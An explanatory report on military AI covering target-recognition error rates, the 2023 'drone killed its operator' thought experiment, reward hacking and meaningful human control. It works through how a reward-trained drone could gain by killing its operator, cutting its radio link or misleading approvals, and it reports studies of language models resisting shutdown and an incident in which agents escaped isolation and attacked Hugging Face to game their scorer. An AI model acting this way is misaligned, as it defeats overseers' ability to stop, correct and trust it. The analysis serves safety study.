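Newer models have also made progress on common sense. They can often work out that a man crouching beside an upturned bicycle with a spanner is repairing it, which makes Sharkey's suspicion that human-level discrimination might be "computationally intractable" look less plausible. Following rules in a physical setting has proved harder. *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing robots, describes a civilian safety test from Google DeepMind that is also called ASIMOV. Every leading model it names, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the rules in at least 30 per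 cent of cases when it had to combine images, physics and the limits of a particular robot. Those models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a model that can describe a scene well clearly does not always act safely in it.

Awareness of the battlefield, unlike common sense, depends on information from elsewhere. Software with access to intercepted messages, earlier video and reports from nearby units might hold more evidence about the man who is digging than a soldier watching him has. A drone can carry some of this from launch, but jamming may block updates. The most capable models also need far more computing power than a small drone can carry. The drones that armies most want to act alone are therefore likely to have weaker models and older information than headquarters has.

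## How often does learned target identification go wrong?

Armed forces rarely release the results of their software tests, so few public figures exist on how often learned target identification goes wrong. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for finding objects and targets with AI, has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Much of what outsiders know about its accuracy comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about it. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she argued that the public can't judge such software without concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't.

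Critics also make claims without giving error rates. GIGA, for example, states that autonomous weapons cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in cities. This is probably right, since a camera often can't show what makes someone a combatant. But none of the published field figures appears to measure how often software mistakes a civilian for a combatant.

### Recent tests on military images

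In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), who work for defence institutes and companies such as Rheinmetall and Kongsberg, tested whether freely available models trained on civilian images were good enough for target detection. They ran eight kinds of detection software on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway, and the best model scored 29.3 per cent. The frames show people, cars, tanks and other vehicles, some in snow or partly behind trees.

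That figure is an average precision, not the share of objects the software got right. A box the software draws around an object counts as correct if it overlaps enough with one a person drew, and average precision combines the results at every confidence threshold into one number. Software could score about 30 by finding 30 per cent of the objects and never drawing a false box, or by finding every object but drawing seven false boxes for every three correct ones at any threshold. The second kind of software would be far more dangerous to bystanders.

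The models did worst on small objects seen from the air, those covering less than about 32 by 32 pixels. On a stricter version of the score, which also requires more exact boxes, no model reached 10 per cent for these objects, while some passed 60 per cent for people covering at least 96 by 96 pixels. A drone searching from high up sees mostly small objects, so it has to select targets in the conditions where the software performs worst.

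Some of these low scores make the software look worse than it was. Some boxes fitted badly because they left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters if the aim is to find the tank. But the test was also easier than the task a weapon would face. Liezenga and colleagues merged cars, buses and tanks into a single class, "vehicle", so a model could get full marks without telling a bus from a tank.

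Training on military images should help, and Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) tried it with 1,700 drone pictures in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*. They made versions of the pictures in greyscale and others that imitated night vision, thermal cameras and light fog, then trained a small, fast model on each version. Between 62 and 75 per cent of the model's detections were correct, and it found between 56 and 67 per cent of the objects. Fog gave the worst results. At those rates, the model would find about 555 of 1,000 real objects and make about 334 false detections.

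Real conditions could be harder, because each model was trained and tested on the same kind of distortion. The "thermal" pictures were ordinary photographs in false colours, with no information about heat. The model's classes include "soldier" but not "civilian", so the only correct output for a bystander is no detection.

There is less evidence from the front, but it is consistent with these findings. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He has little reason to understate what the drones can do, since he sells them.

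All these models are small enough to run quickly, and larger general-purpose models can do better. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) gives examples from a simulation of drones defending a perimeter, in which a cheap language model treated civilian camera drones as threats, while a near-frontier model recognised them and advised against intercepting them. A few pictures can't establish an error rate, but the difference suggests that more capable AI could avoid some of the mistakes made today by models small enough to fit on a drone.

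### Project Maven outside the desert

Project Maven began trying to find objects in drone video automatically in 2017. Its early software sometimes labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. In Somalia, Kraus writes, more than half of its detections were wrong. The software improved in Afghanistan, where some models reached success rates of 70 per cent. The same models dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

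It failed again when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Manson told The Wire China that the software could not recognise objects in snow or distinguish working tanks from those that had lost their turrets. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain their models. The scores eventually recovered. Long after the software went into use in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed.

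According to Air Force Times, Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 show that the Maven software correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The article gives no human figure for those conditions, which also make it harder for people to see, so the gap may be larger or smaller than the 24 points in ordinary conditions.

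None of these percentages comes with a full account of the test. "Correctly identified" could leave out false detections, the errors that endanger civilians. Manson reports that the Maven team itself struggled to say whether its algorithms were better than people, partly because it had no baseline for how well people did.

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that interprets satellite images, takes a much more favourable view of the technology. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) calls computer vision mature and blames institutions for using it too little. This view can be reconciled with Maven's record because Pierson mainly means noticing changes over wide areas and tracking objects for analysts, who can dismiss a false detection in seconds. Pierson accepts that targeting requires finer distinctions, such as telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and labelled images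 that are hard to obtain and keep current. Manson, who investigated American attack drones, said in March 2026 that their automatic target recognition "has not been successful", although it could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

### Images unlike the training images

Maven's trouble in the Philippines and Ukraine is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. Training adjusts a classifier to use whatever features separate the labelled examples. If nearly all the people in those examples stand on pale ground, the classifier may learn to use a dark shape on a pale background as a sign of a person. That sign is missing in a forest, although the people look much the same.

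Testing a detector on more images from the same place doesn't show how well it will work elsewhere. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of software that finds landmines on the ground, compared detectors on familiar images and on images with different terrain and light. The ranking changed, so an army that chose the detector with the best score on familiar images might not get the best one for its next war. Larger models didn't consistently hold up better on the unfamiliar images. Liezenga and colleagues, however, found that larger models scored higher on their military images. Together, the results suggest that size helps in some conditions but can't replace suitable training data.

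Better sensors also solve only part of the problem. Infrared cameras work in the dark, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large differences between infrared image collections in altitude, viewing angle, weather and surroundings. Manson reports that on an unmanned boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can spoil the picture and interrupt tracking.

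The obvious remedy, training on images from everywhere, can improve a model's performance on some images and worsen it on others. When Liezenga and colleagues gave one model extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities, its score on aerial images rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent, but its score on images taken from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9. Armies also lack pictures of the things they most want to find, such as an enemy's missile launchers, which are much harder to photograph than pedestrians. People then have to label the pictures, and Maven's first labellers, volunteers from the US armed forces, were inconsistent and sometimes wrote expletives on the images.

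Software can also detect unfamiliar images and raise an alarm. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares tools that do this, including how long they take to detect a change. The delay matters little for a satellite analyst, but during a drone's final dive, an alarm could stop the attack only if it came within seconds.

### Camouflage, decoys and misleading patterns

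An enemy can cause distribution shift on purpose. Camouflage makes a tank look unlike the tanks in the training images, which mostly leads to missed targets. Decoys look like real targets, so they produce false positives. Neither requires knowledge of the software, and soldiers used both against human observers long before classifiers existed.

Researchers have also shown that deliberately designed patterns can mislead a classifier. Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the classifier's scores, so a pattern that looks meaningless or barely visible to a person may turn a confident "truck" into a confident "bus". These patterns work less reliably outdoors, where distance, angle and light keep changing. Radar systems face this problem too. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that identifies objects in radar images, lists misleading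 patterns and electronic jamming among the disturbances a reliable system would have to withstand.

An army's response to deception may matter as much to civilians as the deception itself. If too many camouflaged tanks escape, commanders will be tempted to lower the confidence threshold, and the system will then mistake more tractors and excavators for tanks. Matviyuk concluded that automatic targeting suits large offensives in which the targets are not camouflaged. Air Force Times reports that he and the other Ukrainian drone makers it interviewed leave the final decision to strike to an operator.

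### High scores for wrong answers

Raising the threshold helps only if mistakes tend to get lower scores than correct answers. An experimental US Air Force program that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021 fell far short of this condition. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program had learned from data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slanting angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its scores implied 90 per cent.

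Simpson gave these figures in a talk, and the article doesn't include the number of images in the test. Several things changed at once, so his account doesn't show how much of the failure came from the angle. But the mismatch is well understood. Training raises the correct label's score on the training images, and nothing in that process lowers scores on images unlike any of them.

Engineers call a classifier calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the labels it scores at about 0.9 are correct. They can correct inflated scores by comparing them with the right answers on new images and rescaling. The correction holds only for conditions like those in the new images, so an army is least able to rely on it in unfamiliar conditions, where it is most needed. People who receive the scores may also not know how to use them. Pierson writes that there is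 little doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations.

### Why half the people flagged could be civilians

Even an accurate classifier can flag many civilians if there are few combatants. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in a district are combatants. The software catches 95 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the civilians, which is much better than any result Maven is known to have achieved. It would still flag about 20 civilians along with 19 combatants.

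| | Combatants | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| In the district | 20 | 980 |
| Flagged | 19 | about 20 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 960 |

The software flags about 39 people, and roughly half of them are civilians. A commander who knew only that it was "95 per cent accurate" might expect one mistake in twenty. That figure describes what happens to combatants, whereas the commander needs to know what share of the flagged people are combatants. If *p* is the share of combatants in the district, *s* the share of combatants the software catches and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, the share of flagged people who are civilians is

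*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

The result depends heavily on *p*. With 200 combatants among the 1,000 people, the same software would flag 190 combatants and 16 civilians, so about 8 per cent of those flagged would be civilians. With two combatants, about 91 per cent would be civilians. Software that performed well in trials against an enemy battalion could therefore flag mostly civilians in a town with a few fighters, even if its error rates stayed the same.

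To reduce the share of civilians among those flagged in the original district to one in twenty, the software would have to wrongly flag only about one civilian in 1,000. Adding other evidence may be easier. The odds that a flagged person is a combatant start at about one to one. If a combatant were ten times as likely as a civilian to be linked to a radio intercept, and the intercept's errors were independent of the camera's, the odds would rise to nearly ten to one. Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency for satellite imagery, told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of data.

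### How much a clean test proves

An army might want to show that its software flags fewer than one civilian in 1,000. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no mistakes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually calculate the largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n* when *p* is small.

If the software makes no mistakes in 100 trials, testers can conclude only that its error rate is below about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, because software with exactly that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. If the software makes a single mistake, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

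The trials also have to be independent, but neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene. The 3,316 frames that Liezenga and colleagues used came from 80 videos, so the number of independent trials might be closer to 80 than to 3,316. If a detector made no mistakes in 80 independent trials, the upper bound on its error rate would be nearly 4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for 3,316 trials.

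Even 3,000 independent trials cover only conditions like the ones tested. To get the same assurance for each combination of five types of terrain and four kinds of weather, an army would need 60,000 trials. The Department of Defense expects its testers to judge how far results apply beyond the test conditions, but no formula can do this for a decoy that the enemy hasn't built yet. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing software meant for another.

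Retraining makes the error rate harder to measure. Manson says the Maven team had its algorithms retrained overnight in the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, which was a sensible response to snow and unfamiliar tanks. But a retrained classifier can make new mistakes on images that the old one handled well, so the old one's successful trials no longer prove much about the new one. Armies can and should quickly retest the software on stored images, but collecting thousands of new ones takes longer than a night. Any new testing requirements from Congress would face the same conflict between updating software quickly and knowing how well it works.

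### People make these mistakes too

None of this would be a reason to prefer human operators if they did worse. People miss things when they watch video for a long time, and software doesn't get tired. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view as American forces were about to launch a drone strike. When the Maven team ran its software on the same video, it detected the shepherd in under a second. Kraus describes a raid in which an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

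In both cases the software found a person, which is easier than establishing who the person is. Some Maven veterans make much larger claims for it. An American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, and one veteran asserted that they would have lived if the project had not been delayed. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. Both could be right, but they are guessing how software would have performed, and they chose these cases because people had got them wrong. A fair comparison would also include cases that people got right.

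The worst recent error seems to have had little to do with image recognition. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed errors in the campaign on overreliance on AI. But Air Force Times cites reports that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence, and says former officials blamed people for failing to update it. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. Better image recognition would not have corrected the coordinates, although an automatic check against public maps might have raised a warning.

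The 84 and 60 per cent figures are still the only sizeable direct public comparison of people and software, and people did better. But the figures are more than two years old, and software in this field improves faster than people do. A person and a program together may do better than either alone, since they tend to miss different things, but only if the person catches the program's errors.

### One flaw in thousands of drones

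Software could make fewer mistakes than people on average and still cause a worse disaster, because identical drones can all make the same mistake in the same place. Suppose 10,000 gunners each meet one tractor, and each has a 1 per cent chance of taking it for a tank. If their mistakes are independent, they will hit about 100 tractors, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose 10,000 identical drones each meet one tractor, and their software mistakes only one model for a tank, which makes up 1 per cent of the tractors. The drones also hit about 100 tractors, but those may all belong to farmers in the same valley.

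A second gunner is also a more useful check than a second drone. If two gunners judge the tractor independently, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. A second drone with the same software and a similar view barely lowers the chance of error, because whatever misled the first will probably mislead it too. An enemy who finds a pattern that fools one drone can use it against every drone with the same software.

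Human mistakes can cluster too, because soldiers share training, orders and prejudices. The outdated record in Minab would have misled any crew that relied on it. Speed makes shared errors more harmful, whether people or machines make them. According to GZERO Media (2026), adding language models raised the number of targets that Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. If 1 per cent were wrong, there would be 50 wrong targets a day instead of 10, before anyone decided whether to strike them.

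An army that finds a flaw in its targeting software can correct every drone with a single update, which it can't do with human gunners. But it has to find the flaw first. A gunner who hits a tractor may see the mistake and report it, whereas a loitering munition destroys itself in the attack, and if it had lost its data link, nobody may ever see the image that led to the error.

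## Did an AI drone attack its own operator in a simulation?

No, the US Air Force never ran a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator. The story comes from a talk an Air Force colonel gave in London in May 2023, and he soon explained that he had been describing a thought experiment. The story illustrates a real flaw in training, which AI programs have exploited many times in games and tests. But the drones now flying in combat lack almost everything such an attack would require.

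### What Colonel Hamilton said

On 23 and 24 May 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held a conference on air combat. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, warned there against relying too much on AI. He had helped develop a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter to stop it hitting the ground, and he was testing jets that software can fly.

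Robinson and Bridgewater reported Hamilton's example for the Society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In his account, a drone in training earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each attack and sometimes refused. The drone then killed the operator, Hamilton said, "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

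Readers had good reason to think that a drone really had attacked its operator in a computer simulation. Robinson and Bridgewater called it a "simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation". They also put it under a heading about Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The Society published the article on 26 May, but few people noticed the passage at first. According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI*, social media accounts began posting screenshots on 31 May, many of them without mentioning that the attack was simulated. News outlets around the world were reporting the story by the next day.

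On 2 June an Air Force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, denied that the simulation had taken place. Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, quoted her as saying, "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." She also suggested that reporters had taken the colonel's comments out of context, which is hard to reconcile with the long quotations in the Society's article. Hamilton's explanation fits those quotations better. He told the Society that he "mis-spoke", that the thought experiment came from outside the military, and that "We've never run that experiment". He added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The Society added his correction to the article the same day.

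The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* said the Air Force's press office might not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. But Hamilton commanded a test group at Eglin, so he was well placed to know, and he withdrew the claim himself. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) noted that outsiders can't check every simulation the Air Force and its partners have run, but found no evidence for Hamilton's original account.

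The correction reached fewer people than the story. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, rated as false an Instagram video posted on the day of the correction. Task & Purpose's article now includes the denial, but its headline is still *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*.

### Training by reward

The drone in Hamilton's example learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Unlike an image classifier, which learns from labelled pictures, the program doesn't have to be shown what to do, which is useful when people don't know the best way to do it.

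The score used to train a system often fails to capture what its designers want. This is called reward misspecification, and it means the system can raise its score by doing something they did not want. The 2022 paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* calls exploiting such a score "reward hacking". It gives the example of language models that learned to produce text that scored very highly with the software judging it but badly with human raters.

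In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, described a program that learned to play Tetris. It paused the game just before the last brick fell, so it never lost. Scharre argued that such programs usually follow their instructions literally or find a loophole in the scoring, and rarely reach some higher understanding and turn on the person in charge.

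A weapon could do great harm through a loophole without attacking its operator. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a weapon tasked with reducing enemy activity, measured by the sound of gunfire. It attacks building sites and firework displays because silencing them also reduces the noise. This case is hypothetical, like Hamilton's, but more plausible because the software needs no information about who is supervising it.

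### Why a penalty doesn't solve the problem

Suppose a simulated drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and may attack any site unless the operator vetoes it. The operator vetoes three of the attacks because civilians are nearby. If the drone obeys, it destroys seven sites and earns 70 points. If it kills the operator before the vetoes arrive, it destroys all ten and earns 100. Training would therefore favour killing the operator, if the program ever tried it.

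A penalty of 50 points for killing the operator cuts that score from 100 to 50, so obeying scores higher. But destroying the radio link also stops the vetoes and still earns 100. The designers penalised only one way of stopping the vetoes, and the drone still scores more without them.

Even the penalty for killing the operator is large enough to deter the drone only if there are few vetoes, because each veto the drone prevents is worth 10 points. If the operator were going to veto six sites, the drone would earn 40 points by obeying and 50 by killing the operator, even after the penalty.

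A better rule awards points only for strikes the operator has approved. The table assumes the drone kills the operator or destroys the link before receiving any approvals.

| What the drone does | Every strike scores | Every strike scores, with a 50-point penalty for killing the operator | Only approved strikes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the three vetoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator and attacks all ten sites | 100 | 50 | 0 |
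| Destroys the radio link and attacks all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Misleads the operator into approving all ten | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under the new rule, the drone gains nothing by silencing the operator. Even if it waited until it had seven approvals before doing so, it would finish with 70 points, the same as for obeying. But it can still gain 30 points by getting the other three strikes approved. If the operator would refuse one of them because of a bus beside the launcher, training would favour a flight path that kept the bus out of the picture. This could happen without the program having any concept of deceit, because flights where the camera happened to miss the bus would have scored more.

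The designers could ask reviewers to check the strikes afterwards and deduct 20 points for each approval they found was based on a misleading picture. If the reviewers caught two of the three, the drone would finish with 60 points and would gain nothing by misleading the operator. If they caught only one, it would finish with 80, so misleading the operator would still raise its score.

Researchers studied this kind of problem well before Hamilton's talk. In *Enter the Matrix*, Harrison (2017) considered a robot with a big red button that sometimes has to be used to stop it from doing something dangerous. If the robot loses reward when its operator presses the button, it may learn to avoid being stopped. Harrison proposed switching the robot's sensors and controls to a virtual world in which it would still appear to be earning its reward. A similar fix for the drone would be to award it 10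 points for each veto it obeyed. It would then earn 100 points whether it obeyed the operator or killed him, so even a small penalty for killing him would make obeying the better choice. But the drone could then earn points by proposing tractors as targets and waiting for the operator to veto them.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes the argument for goals in general. If someone might override a system with a fixed goal, the system can expect to achieve less of that goal, so it benefits from making an override less likely, whatever the goal is. Clark does not conclude that every such system would attack its supervisors, because that depends on the drawbacks of each way of avoiding a veto. Influencing the supervisor may still help the system achieve its goal when removing them would not, as in the bottom row of the table.

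Clark excludes systems that treat a veto as useful information about their own mistakes. Suppose the drone lost 50 points, instead of gaining 10, for each site it hit that had civilians nearby. Attacking all ten sites would then earn 70 − 150, or −80 points, and a veto would help the drone by alerting it to civilians it had missed. Designers can score a simulation this way because they know where every simulated civilian is. But they must also think of every other good reason an operator might have for refusing a strike.

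### What the story requires

The outcome Hamilton described requires a system trained by reward, or one that pursues a goal in a similar way. The system must also model its operator well enough to connect the vetoes with a particular person or radio mast, and it must be free to act on that knowledge by attacking something that is neither a missile site nor an approved target.

A program that learns only by trial and error would have to kill the operator at least once in training to discover that this raised its score. The programmers would therefore have had to put an operator into the simulated world, let the drone attack that operator, and make the vetoes stop when the operator died. The drone could not have attacked an operator who was just a person typing "yes" or "no" outside the simulation. A much more capable system, with broad knowledge of people and radios, might predict that killing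 the operator would stop the vetoes without having tried it.

The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks. It also asked how the drone could fire at all if every strike needed human approval. The most natural answer is that the imaginary drone treated the operator's silence as permission. If it had needed a "yes" for each strike, and separate software had enforced this, killing the operator would have left it unable to attack anything.

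Aircraft engineers already use this kind of separation. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, told the BBC that they always include a second, traditionally programmed computer that can cut off the first if it does something strange (*US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*). This works well for actions that engineers can define in advance, such as leaving a permitted area or firing without a valid approval, but the second computer would not detect that the camera had been pointing away from a bus.

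Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the incident couldn't have happened as Hamilton described it. He thought the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. Shanahan is probably right about a drone the Air Force would put into service, but a simulation has only the safeguards somebody programs into it. A student could write a small simulation that produced Hamilton's result. That would show that the scoring was badly designed, but it would be very little evidence about real drones.

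### Which weapons come closest

A drone with an image classifier and terminal guidance meets none of the three conditions. Its software was never trained with points for destroying anything. The software has no representation of an operator and no way to connect a lost signal with a better result. It steers the drone towards a marked target and can't select a radio mast instead.

Even drones that select their own targets don't fit the story. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) notes that the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator, so there were no vetoes for it to evade. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports a Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The manufacturer said that AI had identified the targets within a selected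 area. No drone in either case attacked the side that launched it, and misidentification is a much better documented danger than drones turning on their operators.

Some newer military software does learn by reward. Helsing, a German defence company, trains its Centaur program by reinforcement learning and says the program can gain decades of virtual air combat experience in 24 hours. Centaur flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter in tests in 2025. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that the program manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. Because the pilot still had to fire, the main risk from a badly designed reward would be misleading advice. For example, if training rewarded hits but did not penalise unjustified cues to fire, the program might learn to give too many.

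Systems built on language models could come closer to meeting the other two conditions. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, so they contain information about commanders, radio links and what happens when an order doesn't arrive. Developers usually also train them partly by reward. The most important factor is which controls the armed forces connect them to.

In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and its partners offered $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's spoken or written intentions into instructions for fleets of autonomous vehicles. In the announcement from DIU (2026), the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group said that people must always understand what the system is doing and why. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI's technology would only translate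 voice commands and would not operate the swarm or select targets. The translation could still leave out part of an order, such as an instruction to avoid a village.

The Pentagon's January strategy goes further, calling for AI agents across the battlefield, while several defence officials wanted to restrict generative AI to translation, according to The Decoder. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps and can use other software. The American company Scout AI has already demonstrated agents that sent out drones and directed them to an unarmed truck. One drone destroyed the truck without human intervention at the time, TechSpot reported. These agents have many more of the abilities the drone in the story would need than a classifier does, but that doesn't mean they would resist a veto.

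### AI agents that acted against instructions

The best evidence on whether such agents obey their supervisors comes from tests of language models, not weapons. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, and some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials even when the instructions told them not to. The results varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instructions.

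Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tested whether a language model controlling a robot dog on patrol would resist being shut down. When the model saw someone press the shutdown button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in the simulated trials.

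These models may not have been trying to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro in a test Palisade devised. The researchers concluded that the model was mistakenly trying to complete what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting shutdown when they told it that allowing shutdown took priority. This is a good reason not to attribute the results to a survival instinct. It is less reassuring about control, because the drone in Hamilton's story was also just completing its task, and an operator in a hurry may not word every order perfectly.

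The most serious case happened in July 2026, outside a planned test of obedience, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a scientist from Redwood Research investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

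According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for ways to fool the software that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. However, the investigators had access to more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did.

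This is much stronger evidence that AI agents may break rules to raise a score than a thought experiment is. It differs from Hamilton's story because the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and did not attack a human supervisor. For anyone planning to put similar agents in charge of weapons, the failed isolation is at least as worrying as the motive. Requiring approval for each strike protects people only if the agent can't forge the approval or bypass the software that checks it.

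## Does a human who approves the strike keep control of it?

A person who approves a strike controls it only if they know what the weapon will hit, have time to judge whether it should, and can still refuse. Requiring their approval does not guarantee these conditions. An officer who has a few seconds for each target and sees only what the software displays may have very little effect on the outcome.

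### What meaningful human control requires

Many states and campaign groups want armed forces to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, so that people understand, limit and can stop the use of force. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, again urged states to preserve it. Nobody has produced a definition that everyone accepts, but Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four elements that recur:

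- The users have enough training, and the system gives them clear and reliable information.
- They can change its settings, switch it off or stop a particular attack, and have time to understand what is happening first.
- Engineers have tested the system enough to make its behaviour predictable.
- Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

Human Rights Watch adds that the speed and number of decisions must stay within what users can mentally handle.

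Suppose an officer approves a drone's attack on a tank beside a road. If the software shows her only the tank, she can't know that a bus has broken down next to it. If she sees the bus but has three seconds to decide, she may not work out whether anyone is on board. If the link then fails, she can't stop the drone even if she has realized there are people on the bus. Limits on the mission's area and length also matter, because a road that is empty when she approves the attack may be busy a few hours later.

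The UN expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while US policy requires appropriate human judgment but does not require a human to approve each attack.

### Approving each strike or setting limits in advance

An army can have a person approve each strike, or it can restrict in advance what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Approval lets a person react if a bus arrives after launch, but it requires a working link, a useful picture and enough people to review the strikes. Advance limits work without a link but can't take account of the bus. An army can use both methods, and it needs much tighter limits when nobody will be able to approve the strike.

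Hepworth and colleagues think the aim should be "meaningful human command" rather than "control". In their view, control suits machines that need close supervision but fails when an enemy jams the link or acts faster than the supervisor can. Their idea comes from mission command, an approach with Prussian origins in which a commander states an operation's purpose, desired result and constraints, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. An autonomous machine would act as one of these subordinates, within the commander's intent.

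Mission command works with people because they understand what an order leaves out. A lieutenant ordered to stop all traffic on a road knows that his commander did not mean him to fire on an ambulance. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an assessment that mutual trust, one of the main principles of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding applies only in part. For a simple drone, the commander's intent is just a set of programmed limits, such as a class of target, an area and a time limit. Supporters of meaningful human control already want those limits. The proposal would add something for machines that can interpret an order sensibly, but an army would first have to show that its machines can.

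An earlier version of the idea, which Devitt proposed in 2023, would be easier to check. It uses "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave about their medical care, to set out which actions a machine may take in a range of foreseeable situations.

### When people trust software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Experiments have found both, and either could make human approval less useful.

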